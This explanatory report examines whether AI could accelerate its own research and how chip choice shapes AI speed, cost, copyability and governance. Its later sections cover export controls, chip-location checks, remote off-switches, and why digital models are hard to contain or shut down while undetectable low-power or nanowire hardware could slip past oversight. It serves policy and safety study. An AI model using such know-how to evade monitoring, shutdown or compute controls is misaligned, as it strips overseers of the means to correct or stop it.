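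Other evidence gives the pessimistic version some support. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so small experiments would have understated its value. But small experiments work well if researchers know how to extrapolate from them. If a test using a thousandth of the computing power of a full-size one is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests in place of one full-size test, and AI researchers might become very good at designing them.

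### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. The tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone means the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

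Tadepalli measures capability with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people still did half of all research, they would do about 3 percent of it after three doublings. This assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests.

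Even when Tadepalli credits software with only 46 percent of this growth, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns for efficiency are 1.07, barely above it. In a simulation that varied all the inputs, both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It also doesn't account for one obstacle, a possible shortage of computing for experiments.

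The answer depends strongly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Cannell's first premise would also matter here, since a learner that can't beat the brain would eventually stop becoming more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues test the whole loop at once, using Epoch AI's index of model ability:

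1. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both grown threefold a year, so r is 1. Research effort must then double for the next doubling of software to come as quickly as the last.
3. The 4.5 points would therefore have to double research productivity, which takes about 15 percent per point.
4. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes research only about 1.5 times as productive.

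By this calculation, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, though Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The conclusion also depends heavily on uncertain growth rates. If software has improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, r is about 2 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below their estimate. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year because companies now use many AI agents, the threshold rises again.

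A loop can also start and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a step AI can improve and half from a step it can't. Even if AI made the first step free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect short bursts of progress like this, because AI is better at improving things that are easy to check. For the same reason, AI could surpass people at designing algorithms without surpassing them at everything else.

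### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the direct evidence is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Favaro and Clark. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these numbers, think the upward trend is clear but the sizes are hard to interpret.

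An engineer who produces four times as much code doesn't necessarily do four times as much research. Even if AI had quadrupled research labour, output would rise only 1.6-fold with the same chips and an elasticity of 0.5.

Models working without help have had mixed results in tests. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Reviewers in one experiment rated research ideas from AI highly compared with people's, but another group of researchers found weaknesses in both how models choose ideas and how they carry them out.

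In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded to the trend by moving its forecast dates much earlier. The forecasters who wrote the update all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Outsiders can't easily check such estimates, because companies don't publish how much of their research budget is spent on running AI researchers or how fast their software is improving.

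### Does it matter whether chips or software come last?

In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that the speed of the transition depends on whether software or hardware comes last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level machines are expensive, and their numbers grow only as chips get cheaper. If software comes last, enough chips already exist when the program works, so its owners can run many copies at once and have them work on better software. People often call this existing stock of chips a hardware overhang.

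Cannell's view in 2022 fits the second case. He thought the main obstacle was missing knowledge, and that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could already train a brain-sized model on about a thousand graphics chips. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, such an obstacle makes an abrupt change more likely, which counts against his forecast of a slow one.

It also weakens the final step of his 2015 argument. Two routes can end at the same efficiency but differ in how many suitable chips exist when AI reaches human level. If human-level AI required a new neuromorphic chip, the first machines would be scarce until factories could make more, whereas better software for graphics chips would run on hardware that already exists. Chips that train a model with 1e26 FLOP in 100 days perform about as many operations per second as 12,000 brains, using Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain.

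Companies already use those chips for their best models, so each improvement in software has some of its effect as it arrives. This makes the overhang smaller than Shulman and Sandberg's argument suggests. But a company can quickly move chips to a different use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

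## Would different hardware change how fast AI thinks, what it costs and how many copies run?

Chips that perform as many operations as 12,000 brains could in principle run 12,000 minds at human speed, or 12 minds at a thousand times human speed. The hardware determines which of these a company gets, even if every design uses the same energy for the same amount of thought. Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2015.

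### One fast mind or many copies

On neuromorphic chips, a large mind needs a lot of expensive silicon, but it can use each connection very often. Wei Dai concluded that the first human-level machines might cost a huge amount per hour and still do each piece of work more cheaply than a person:

**cost per hour's worth of human thought = machine's cost per hour ÷ its speed relative to a person**

If a machine costs $10,000 an hour and thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, the equivalent of an hour of human thought costs $10. However, the owner has to pay for all the machine's silicon before it can think at all.

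According to *Brain Efficiency*, running one copy of a brain-sized model on graphics chips would cost about as much as running 1,000. A graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for one brain at brain speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold one. A brain-sized model would therefore need about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. In the discussion of the essay, Cannell added that a million chips would run a million copies rather than make one copy think a thousand times faster.

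The speed at which a chip can read a model from memory limits how fast the model runs. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read all of its memory about 42 times a second. If a model fills that memory and uses all its connections at every step, no copy can take more than about 42 steps a second.

This limit is somewhat looser than Cannell said, because engineers can spread a model over more chips so that each has less to read. Using ten times as many chips raises the limit to about 420 steps a second. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network. Cerebras (2026) explains that beyond a certain number of chips, these exchanges take so long that adding more makes the model slower.

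Newer graphics chips fit Cannell's account even better, because computing power has grown faster than memory, which favours running more copies rather than faster ones. He puts the brain's storage at 1e15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which would fit in seven of Nvidia's current GB300 racks. The 504 chips in those racks could do the arithmetic for more than 7,000 brains, even at 1e15 operations a second each.

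### What speed costs in energy

Brain cells can fire up to about 1,000 times a second. Cannell estimates that a neuromorphic machine with as many synapses as a brain would use about 10 watts at that speed. Each operation takes the same energy at any speed, so a machine running 1,000 times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. A machine running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a brain, it would become hotter than the surface of the sun.

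The 10-kilowatt version looks possible. It would give off 100 watts per square centimetre over the surface area Cannell allows for a brain. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the average for Cerebras' largest chip at roughly 50 watts per square centimetre, and the company already cools that chip with chilled water.

Cannell thought a slow brain was the best use of 10 watts, because a fast machine with the same power could have only a small memory, and a learner needs memory to store its experience. But a company isn't limited to 10 watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 10 kilowatts of electricity costs a dollar an hour.

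The table compares two ways to use those 10 kilowatts.

| | 1,000 copies at human speed | One copy at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thought in one day | 1,000 days' worth | 1,000 days' worth |
| A 30-day problem in which each step depends on the last | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| 1,000 unrelated one-day problems | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time that passes during a day's worth of thought | 1 day | 86 seconds |
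| Separate agents | 1,000 | 1 |

On neuromorphic hardware, a thousand slow minds would need a thousand times as much silicon as one fast mind, which is why Wei Dai expected faster minds to make thought cheaper. On graphics chips, copies can share one stored model, so speed doesn't bring that saving.

The fast mind has a large advantage even when only part of a job has to be done in order. If a project needs 1,000 days of thought and a tenth of it must be done in order, the copies take about 101 days and the fast mind takes one.

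Many copies have an advantage over one fast mind when much of the work is waiting for events in the outside world. If each of 1,000 tasks takes an hour of thought followed by an hour's experiment, a thousand copies can finish everything in two hours, given enough laboratories. A fast mind that completes one task before starting the next needs about six weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting. It could avoid most of the delay by working on other tasks while experiments run, but it would then have to keep track of up to a thousand unfinished tasks.

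Human checking also slows the fast mind down. Suppose a supervisor spends ten minutes checking each day's worth of thought, and the machine waits for approval before continuing. The fast mind then works at only about 126 times human speed. The thousand copies need 167 hours of checking a day, which 21 people working eight-hour shifts could share. Extra supervisors can't help the fast mind in the same way, because it must wait for approval of each step before starting the next.

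Many agents can run at once without differing much. A thousand copies on graphics chips can have different instructions and conversations, but they share one set of connection strengths and probably many of the same weaknesses. Separate neuromorphic machines could each learn different things. In 2022 Cannell imagined neuromorphic hardware running 1,000 different minds, one instance of each, at 100 times human speed. Graphics chips at the same price would run 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed, and he thought these chips couldn't compete. Such a large difference in outcomes is hard to reconcile with his doubt in 2015 that the choice of hardware mattered much.

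### How much faster are today's fast chips?

Nobody sells a brain-sized neuromorphic machine, but chips that keep a model in fast memory inside the processor have a similar cost structure. Cerebras makes the largest such chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip has 44 gigabytes of memory and could in theory read all of it about 480,000 times a second, over 11,000 times as often as an H100 could read all of its own.

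The difference in practice is much smaller. OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's Standard service. According to Cerebras, both services use the same model, numerical precision and settings, which makes the comparison a useful test of hardware.

The table also includes two open models. The figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion connections, come from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Those for gpt-oss-120b come from TechIntelPro's *Cerebras and Core42 launch OpenAI’s gpt-oss-120B at record speeds in 2025* (2025).

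| Model and comparison | Tokens a second without Cerebras | Tokens a second on Cerebras | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia B200 system | 900 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest graphics-chip service | about 146 | 981 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard service | about 54 | 750 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6, median service | about 43 | 981 | 23 |

The larger ratios overstate the effect of the chip. The fastest graphics-chip service for Kimi K2.6 is more than three times as fast as the median, probably in part because it handles fewer users at once. The advantage over graphics chips set up for speed is closer to three- to sevenfold.

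With about four tokens to every three words, a person speaks at 3 to 5 tokens a second. The Standard service therefore already writes more than ten times as fast as people talk, and the Cerebras version at least 150 times as fast. (Tokens are a poor measure of thought, since a model may need many more of them than a person needs words.)

Whole tasks speed up less than writing does. Cerebras found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering work 5.6 times faster on its chips. If f is the share of the original time that the model spent producing tokens, and that part became 14 times faster, then:

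**1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − f) + f ÷ 14**

This gives an f of 0.88. The remaining 12 percent, which includes waiting for software tools, would limit the speedup to about 8.7 times even with an infinitely fast chip. On hard exam questions, where the model spends more of its time writing, the measured speedup was 6.9 times.

Even a gain of that size can change how people work. OpenAI reports that its researchers usually start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With the faster service, they can begin to fit several rounds into a working day. That helps only if the experiments are short, because generating text faster doesn't shorten a training run.

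### Paying for speed

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists what customers pay for GPT-6 Astra at different speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the speed of the Fast service.

| Service | Speed | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | not guaranteed | $25 |
| Standard | 1 | $50 |
| Fast | up to 2.5 times | $100 |
| Ultrafast | up to 8 times | $300 |

An Ultrafast agent writes eight times as many tokens an hour as a Standard agent, at six times the price per token, so it costs 48 times as much per hour. The same money would pay for 48 Standard agents, which together would write six times as much as the Ultrafast agent. At these prices, the fast agent costs more both per hour and per unit of work, whereas Wei Dai expected fast machines to cost more per hour but less per unit of work.

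Memory explains much of the extra cost of Cerebras chips. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost about $450,000. Their example for DeepSeek V4, a large Chinese model, uses 24 systems. For the same price, a customer could buy five racks of Nvidia's graphics chips with about 95 times as much memory. The extra memory lets the racks serve many more people, because memory has to hold intermediate results for each conversation as well as the model itself.

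Running only one fast copy of a large model would also be inefficient. Engineers have to divide the model among several wafers, which work in sequence like an assembly line, so a single user leaves most of them idle. Keeping 24 wafers busy requires at least 24 batches of work in progress. Fast chips therefore still run many copies, though fewer than graphics chips of the same price.

Prices can also be well above costs. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, and Xie and colleagues believe this fast version was the company's most profitable service. In April 2026 it accounted for 80 percent of AI spending at their firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry. Many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to a newer Claude model that had no fast version.

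The closest thing to Wei Dai's forecast is a chip with one model permanently wired in, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run. The Canadian company Taalas has built one for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives its speed as about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 2,000 on Cerebras's chips and 600 on Groq's. The chip also costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power, according to CNX Software (2026).

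But the wired-in model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from July 2024, so it was already 19 months old when the chip came out (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Taalas also had to compress the connection strengths to 3 and 6 bits. At 8 billion connections per chip, a model with a trillion connections would need about 125 chips, and its owner would have to replace them all to install a better model.

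### Would competition remove the differences?

Graphics chips closed much of Cerebras' speed lead in seven weeks. On 1 October 2026, Harris (2026) announced in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that GPT-6 Astra's fastest service ran on Nvidia's Blackwell graphics chips at up to eight times the model's Standard speed. GPT-5.6 Sol had run on Cerebras hardware at up to 14 times its own Standard speed. The two models have different Standard speeds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the remaining difference may be less than twofold.

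Software provided part of the gain. Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running models, said that GPT-6 Astra can write very efficient programs for Nvidia's chips. This is good evidence for Cannell's view that clever software can replace clever hardware, at least within this range of speeds.

Newer graphics chips are also improving most at serving each user quickly, where they were weakest. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 racks produce 20 times as many tokens as H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as many when each user gets 120.

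Nvidia now sells both types of chip. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* describes a system in which graphics chips process the user's text and Groq chips generate the answer. The Groq chips reached 3,400 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion connections. But a rack of 256 Groq chips holds only 128 gigabytes of data, so a model with a trillion connections stored at 4 bits each would fill four racks.

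Competition between AI companies can change prices more than the choice of speed does. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, by about 80 percent, to $1.20 per million tokens written. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on the company. The newer GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50, according to OpenAI, a twelvefold fall from the price before the July cut and twice the size of the Ultrafast premium. That premium is temporarily lower for GPT-6.2 models, whose Ultrafast versions cost three times the Standard price until the end of February 2027.

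Competition can make AI cheaper at every speed, but fast AI can still cost more than slow AI because fast memory still takes up a lot of space. Cerebras' latest wafer has only 10 percent more memory than the one before, and the company's next system uses the same wafer.

Electricity also limits how many fast agents a company can run, because fast services use smaller batches, which take more energy per token. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money, and is designing its own chip to get as much work as possible from each watt. Running one fast agent may therefore use power that could have run several slower ones.

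Catching up also takes time. OpenAI first offered the Cerebras service only to a small group of customers, and its 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing will arrive in stages until 2028. In 2022 Cannell predicted that if human-level AI appeared suddenly, the price of graphics chips would skyrocket until factories could make more. High prices would reduce the profit from renting fast chips but wouldn't give latecomers more chips. Competition may remove most of the differences in speed and cost over several years, but if AI research accelerates sharply, the transition could be over before then.

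## Would different hardware change who controls AI and how safe it is?

Governments can limit who builds advanced AI mainly by limiting who gets advanced chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of graphics chips, and very few companies can make them. If cheap, low-power chips could do the same work, or if better software made ordinary computers sufficient, governments would lose much of this control. The choice between improving hardware and improving software could therefore affect who controls AI even if both result in the same energy use per task.

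### Why chips are easier to control than software

Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control them more easily than data, algorithms or trained models:

1. They are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts, even without its cooling.
2. Their owners can keep other people from using them. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the encryption method RSA.
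3. Officials can count them and measure their speed.
4. Few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Governments could also check where chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded request and times the response. If the response arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. Several dozen servers would be enough, and they might cost less than a million dollars over several years.

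Remote off-switches need more research. In one design, a chip stops working unless a regulator regularly renews its licence. Many governments would object to giving other countries that power over their computers. New chips also take years to replace old ones, so off-switches wouldn't help if better software let people build dangerous AI on chips they already own.

### Would these controls survive better chips or better software?

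Training a model with 1e26 FLOP in 100 days takes at least 12,000 H100s, which use about 15 megawatts with their servers. Neuromorphic chips that performed 1e15 operations a second on 10 watts, as Cannell thinks a brain may do, could do the same training on about 120 kilowatts. That is roughly what 100 American homes use, so inspectors who look for large power connections would probably miss the project.

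Chips that are easy to hide may still be hard to get. If neuromorphic chips needed the same advanced factories as graphics chips, governments could track them from the start, and at first there would be very few. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Governments would lose this advantage if people could make AI chips without huge factories, but Barnett thinks that is unlikely to happen soon, since new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

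Better software is a more immediate threat to these controls. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A gaming card that performs 1e14 operations a second completes about 1e21 in 100 days, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the training run above. At those rates, software would improve enough within 3 to 10 years for the card to train an equally capable model in 100 days.

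It would probably take longer than that, because the 60-fold estimate includes small models that learned from the outputs of larger ones, and some of the biggest software gains have mostly helped large training runs. But governments would struggle to slow software progress by limiting researchers' access to chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically.

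The table shows how each change would affect the four advantages that chips give governments.

| | Graphics chips today | Cheap, low-power chips | Much better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to hide | Yes | No | No, once a few chips are enough |
| Easy to withhold | Yes | Only while few exist | No, because people already own enough chips |
| Easy to measure | Yes | Only with suitable units | Yes, but limits need constant lowering |
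| Few manufacturers | Yes | Only if they need advanced factories | Yes, but this matters less |

Better software also helps whoever has the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects: more developers can afford a given ability, and each developer can achieve more with the same budget. The largest developer therefore reaches new abilities first and has advanced further by the time smaller ones catch up.

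*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that governments probably only need to control the most advanced models at any time, even as older abilities spread. This works if the danger comes from being behind a rival, but not if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that model remains dangerous after better ones exist. Against that danger, the leaders' head start helps only if governments use the time to prepare defences.

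Controls on chips also become much less effective once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would then have to monitor small groups of chips as well as the largest data centres.

### The US rule on renting chips

US export controls are the best available test of whether software can make up for restricted hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It relaxed this policy slightly in January 2026, when officials began to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

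Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But a company could rent computing over the internet without receiving any chips. BIS said that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the export controls in this way.

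The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between them.
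- Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as 16,000 units:

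**12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s**

In 100 days at full speed, 750 H100s would complete about 6.5e24 operations, a fifteenth of a 1e26-operation training run. But their memory could hold about a hundred copies of a model with a trillion connections stored at 4 bits each. The limit therefore hinders training a leading model much more than running one.

The same limit, designed for graphics chips, could be far too generous for neuromorphic chips, which work like brains. By Cannell's figures, a brain performs 1e14 to 1e15 8-bit operations a second, or 800 to 8,000 units. If officials counted each synaptic event as one operation, a data centre could therefore hold 1,500 to 15,000 brain-sized neuromorphic machines without reaching the limit. By contrast, 750 H100s have 60 terabytes of memory, less than half of what a single brain-sized model would need by Cannell's figures.

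### What have Chinese companies achieved under the controls?

Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that major Chinese advances had put pressure on American companies. In early December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated from test scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

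This doesn't show that clever software replaced advanced chips, because Chinese companies still used advanced chips. Some rented American ones in overseas data centres. They also relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a software technique, but it lets a company benefit from the computing someone else used to train the stronger model.

People disagree about how much distillation helped narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Neither account is very reliable, because the US government has an interest in blaming distillation and Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down.

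The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion connections. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

Z.AI managed to release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion connections. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, better software has made up for a three- to fourfold difference in size. That is useful, but the gap between a restricted company's chips and a leading company's could become far larger.

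Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Suppose each new model is three months behind the leaders when it comes out. Just before the next release, Moonshot would be nine months behind on a six-month schedule and 15 months behind on a one-year schedule.

Moonshot expects that losing the chips would slow it considerably but not stop it. That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has a reason to sound pessimistic. Others also expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. But it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the chip rule, because American companies are restricting distillation at the same time.

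The controls could also weaken themselves over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each new restriction gives rival countries another reason to build their own supply of chips. China was already trying to do this before 2022, but the controls have made it more urgent. If China succeeds, the United States will have less influence over who can train advanced AI.

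### AI that can be copied and AI that can't

All the models discussed so far are digital, so people can copy them exactly from one machine to another. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls such AI "immortal" because it survives the loss of any particular computer. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he contrasts it with "mortal" AI, which can run only on the device where it learned.

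Mortal AI could use much less energy. Digital chips need precise manufacturing and a lot of power so that every copy of a program does exactly the same thing. An analog chip could instead compute with the physical behaviour of its parts. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that manufacturing makes each of these chips slightly different. A network can learn to work around the quirks of its own chip, but its connection strengths then won't work properly on another.

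The only way to pass on what such a device knows is to have a new device imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this kind of education slow and painful, and a rough calculation shows why. A digital model with a trillion connections, stored at 4 bits each, contains 4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit connection can copy all of them in about seven minutes. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a teacher that wrote 750 tokens a second would need about ten years to convey as many. (A student could learn much of the teacher's behaviour from fewer bits, and it would learn faster if it also saw the teacher's probabilities for other words.)

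Hinton expects digital AI to learn more despite its higher energy use. Thousands of identical copies can train on different data and then average the changes to their connections, so each copy learns what the others learned. He also thinks that backpropagation, the standard training method on digital chips, works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analog hardware.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues the opposite, that AI with general human-like intelligence may need to be mortal, meaning tied to its hardware. Its strongest evidence is that the human brain, the only known example of such intelligence, is mortal. But brains had no way to copy themselves, so evolution never tested minds that could move between hardware. Digital models already do much of the work that people do, and nobody has built a mortal system of comparable ability.

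If Hinton is right, the most energy-efficient hardware won't necessarily be the most widely used, because being able to copy a model is worth a lot of extra energy. That would weaken Cannell's claim that economic pressure pushes AI towards brain-like designs.

Most neuromorphic chips today aren't mortal in this sense. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are digital, so their owners can copy a model from one chip to another. An analog chip that loads its connection strengths from a file isn't fully mortal either, because the file survives if the chip breaks.

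### Theft, shutdown and inspection

Mortal AI would be easier to contain than digital AI but harder to test.

| | Digital AI | Mortal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place | A thief has to take the device or imitate its outputs |
| Shutdown | Other copies may survive | Destroying the device destroys the AI |
| Testing | Results for one copy apply to all | People have to test each device |
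| Repair | Engineers can update every copy or restore an old version | Engineers have to retrain each device |

Barnett estimates that the leading open models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips, and saved versions from earlier stages. So nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

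A government that destroyed a mortal AI could be much more confident that it was gone than with a digital one. The owner might resist, though, because destroying the device would permanently erase everything the AI had learned. Owners of digital AI can pause it and restart it later without losing anything, which should make them more willing to do so when something looks wrong.

Digital AI has its clearest advantage in testing. Researchers can put a digital model in the same state a thousand times, change one word of the question each time and compare the answers. They can also read every connection strength exactly. A mortal device that keeps learning might change during the test, and measuring all its parts could be impractical.

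Rager and Webster considered an extreme case in a LessWrong post: networks of nanowires, which are wires far thinner than a hair. Researchers can make such a network by placing a drop of liquid containing nanowires on a surface. The wires settle at random, so every device is different. Signals passing through the network can strengthen or break its connections, somewhat as experience changes synapses.

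Rager and Webster worry that such devices could be hard to understand and easy to make. The devices don't need the clean factories that governments can monitor, and hobbyists might one day build them from kits. Rager and Webster compare this with the problem of controlling 3D-printed weapons. They knew of nobody studying how to interpret AI at the level of this hardware.

They also suggest a partial solution. An ordinary computer would probably have to train the network at first, by adjusting extra signals that it feeds in, and inspectors could study the computer's record of this training. Research on the physics of nanowires might also show how large networks behave, even if every network has a different layout. But a description of the parts may not be enough to explain how the whole behaves, as biologists found with the worm *C. elegans*.

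The danger is remote for now. Rager and Webster acknowledge that the networks have mostly short-term memory and that nobody knew how to train them by controlling their physical connections alone. A commenter asked whether the approach could compete with other hardware. If it can't, few people will use it for advanced AI, even if it is cheap to make.

### Would brain-like AI be safer?

Brain-like hardware and brain-like AI are different. A neuromorphic chip can run a language model, and a graphics chip can simulate a brain. But Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that efficiency connects the two, because if brains are close to the physical limits, economically competitive AI will have to work much as they do.

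Cannell thinks this would make AI easier to understand. He expects brain-like AI to resemble a simulated person and to need an upbringing roughly like a child's. If he is right, researchers who want AI to be benevolent could learn more from neuroscience and psychology than from abstract mathematics, and they should study how brains develop concern for other people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, reached a less reassuring conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, summarises his comparison of three routes to human-level AI:

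- AI designed from scratch might be orderly enough for its designers to give it the values they choose.
- AI that borrows some principles from the brain would be messier, so it would be harder to give it chosen values. It also wouldn't automatically have human safeguards such as compassion.
- Whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain, would be messy too, but would inherit that person's values.

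Bostrom considered partly brain-like AI the most dangerous kind. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety first falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it nears an exact copy.

Cannell's best reply is that designing an orderly AI from scratch may not be realistic. Today's leading models are evidence for this, because they are already messy in the way that worried Bostrom. Nobody wrote their abilities line by line, and their connections are hard to interpret. Borrowing more from the brain might therefore add little mess, and it could add useful knowledge about how people acquire values.

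But there is also a good reply to Bostrom's argument, which is that efficiency affects how well a system learns and predicts, not what it tries to achieve. Some people have little compassion even though their brains use about as much energy as anyone else's. Engineers could copy the brain's methods of learning without copying whatever makes most children care about others. Raising the machine like a child might not make it care either, because children start with social instincts that the machine might lack.

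Cannell expected AI to use computing and data in brain-like ways, but the evidence so far doesn't fit that prediction very well. Language models train on far more text than a child hears. They often respond like people anyway, most likely because people wrote much of what they learned from. If so, how human-like AI is may depend more on the choice of training data than on the choice of chip.

Eth thinks the safest plan would be to develop whole brain emulation first. People could choose intelligent and ethical volunteers to copy, and psychologists can already screen people for antisocial tendencies. The copies could then help design more powerful AI safely. He admits that competition might instead favour copies of whoever was most profitable. Research on emulation could also produce partly brain-like AI before it produces a full emulation, which is one reason Bostrom preferred to go directly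 to AI designed from scratch.

Whether hardware or software improves faster could influence which kind of AI comes first. Brain emulation needs a lot of computing power because it has to reproduce many details of a brain that other designs can leave out. Cheap chips would therefore help it, while rapid software progress makes other kinds of AI more likely to come first. But Eth thinks emulation also needs tiny probes that can record activity inside living synapses, which better chips alone won't provide. Since language models already do a growing share of AI research, emulation is unlikely to come first whichever chips companies choose.
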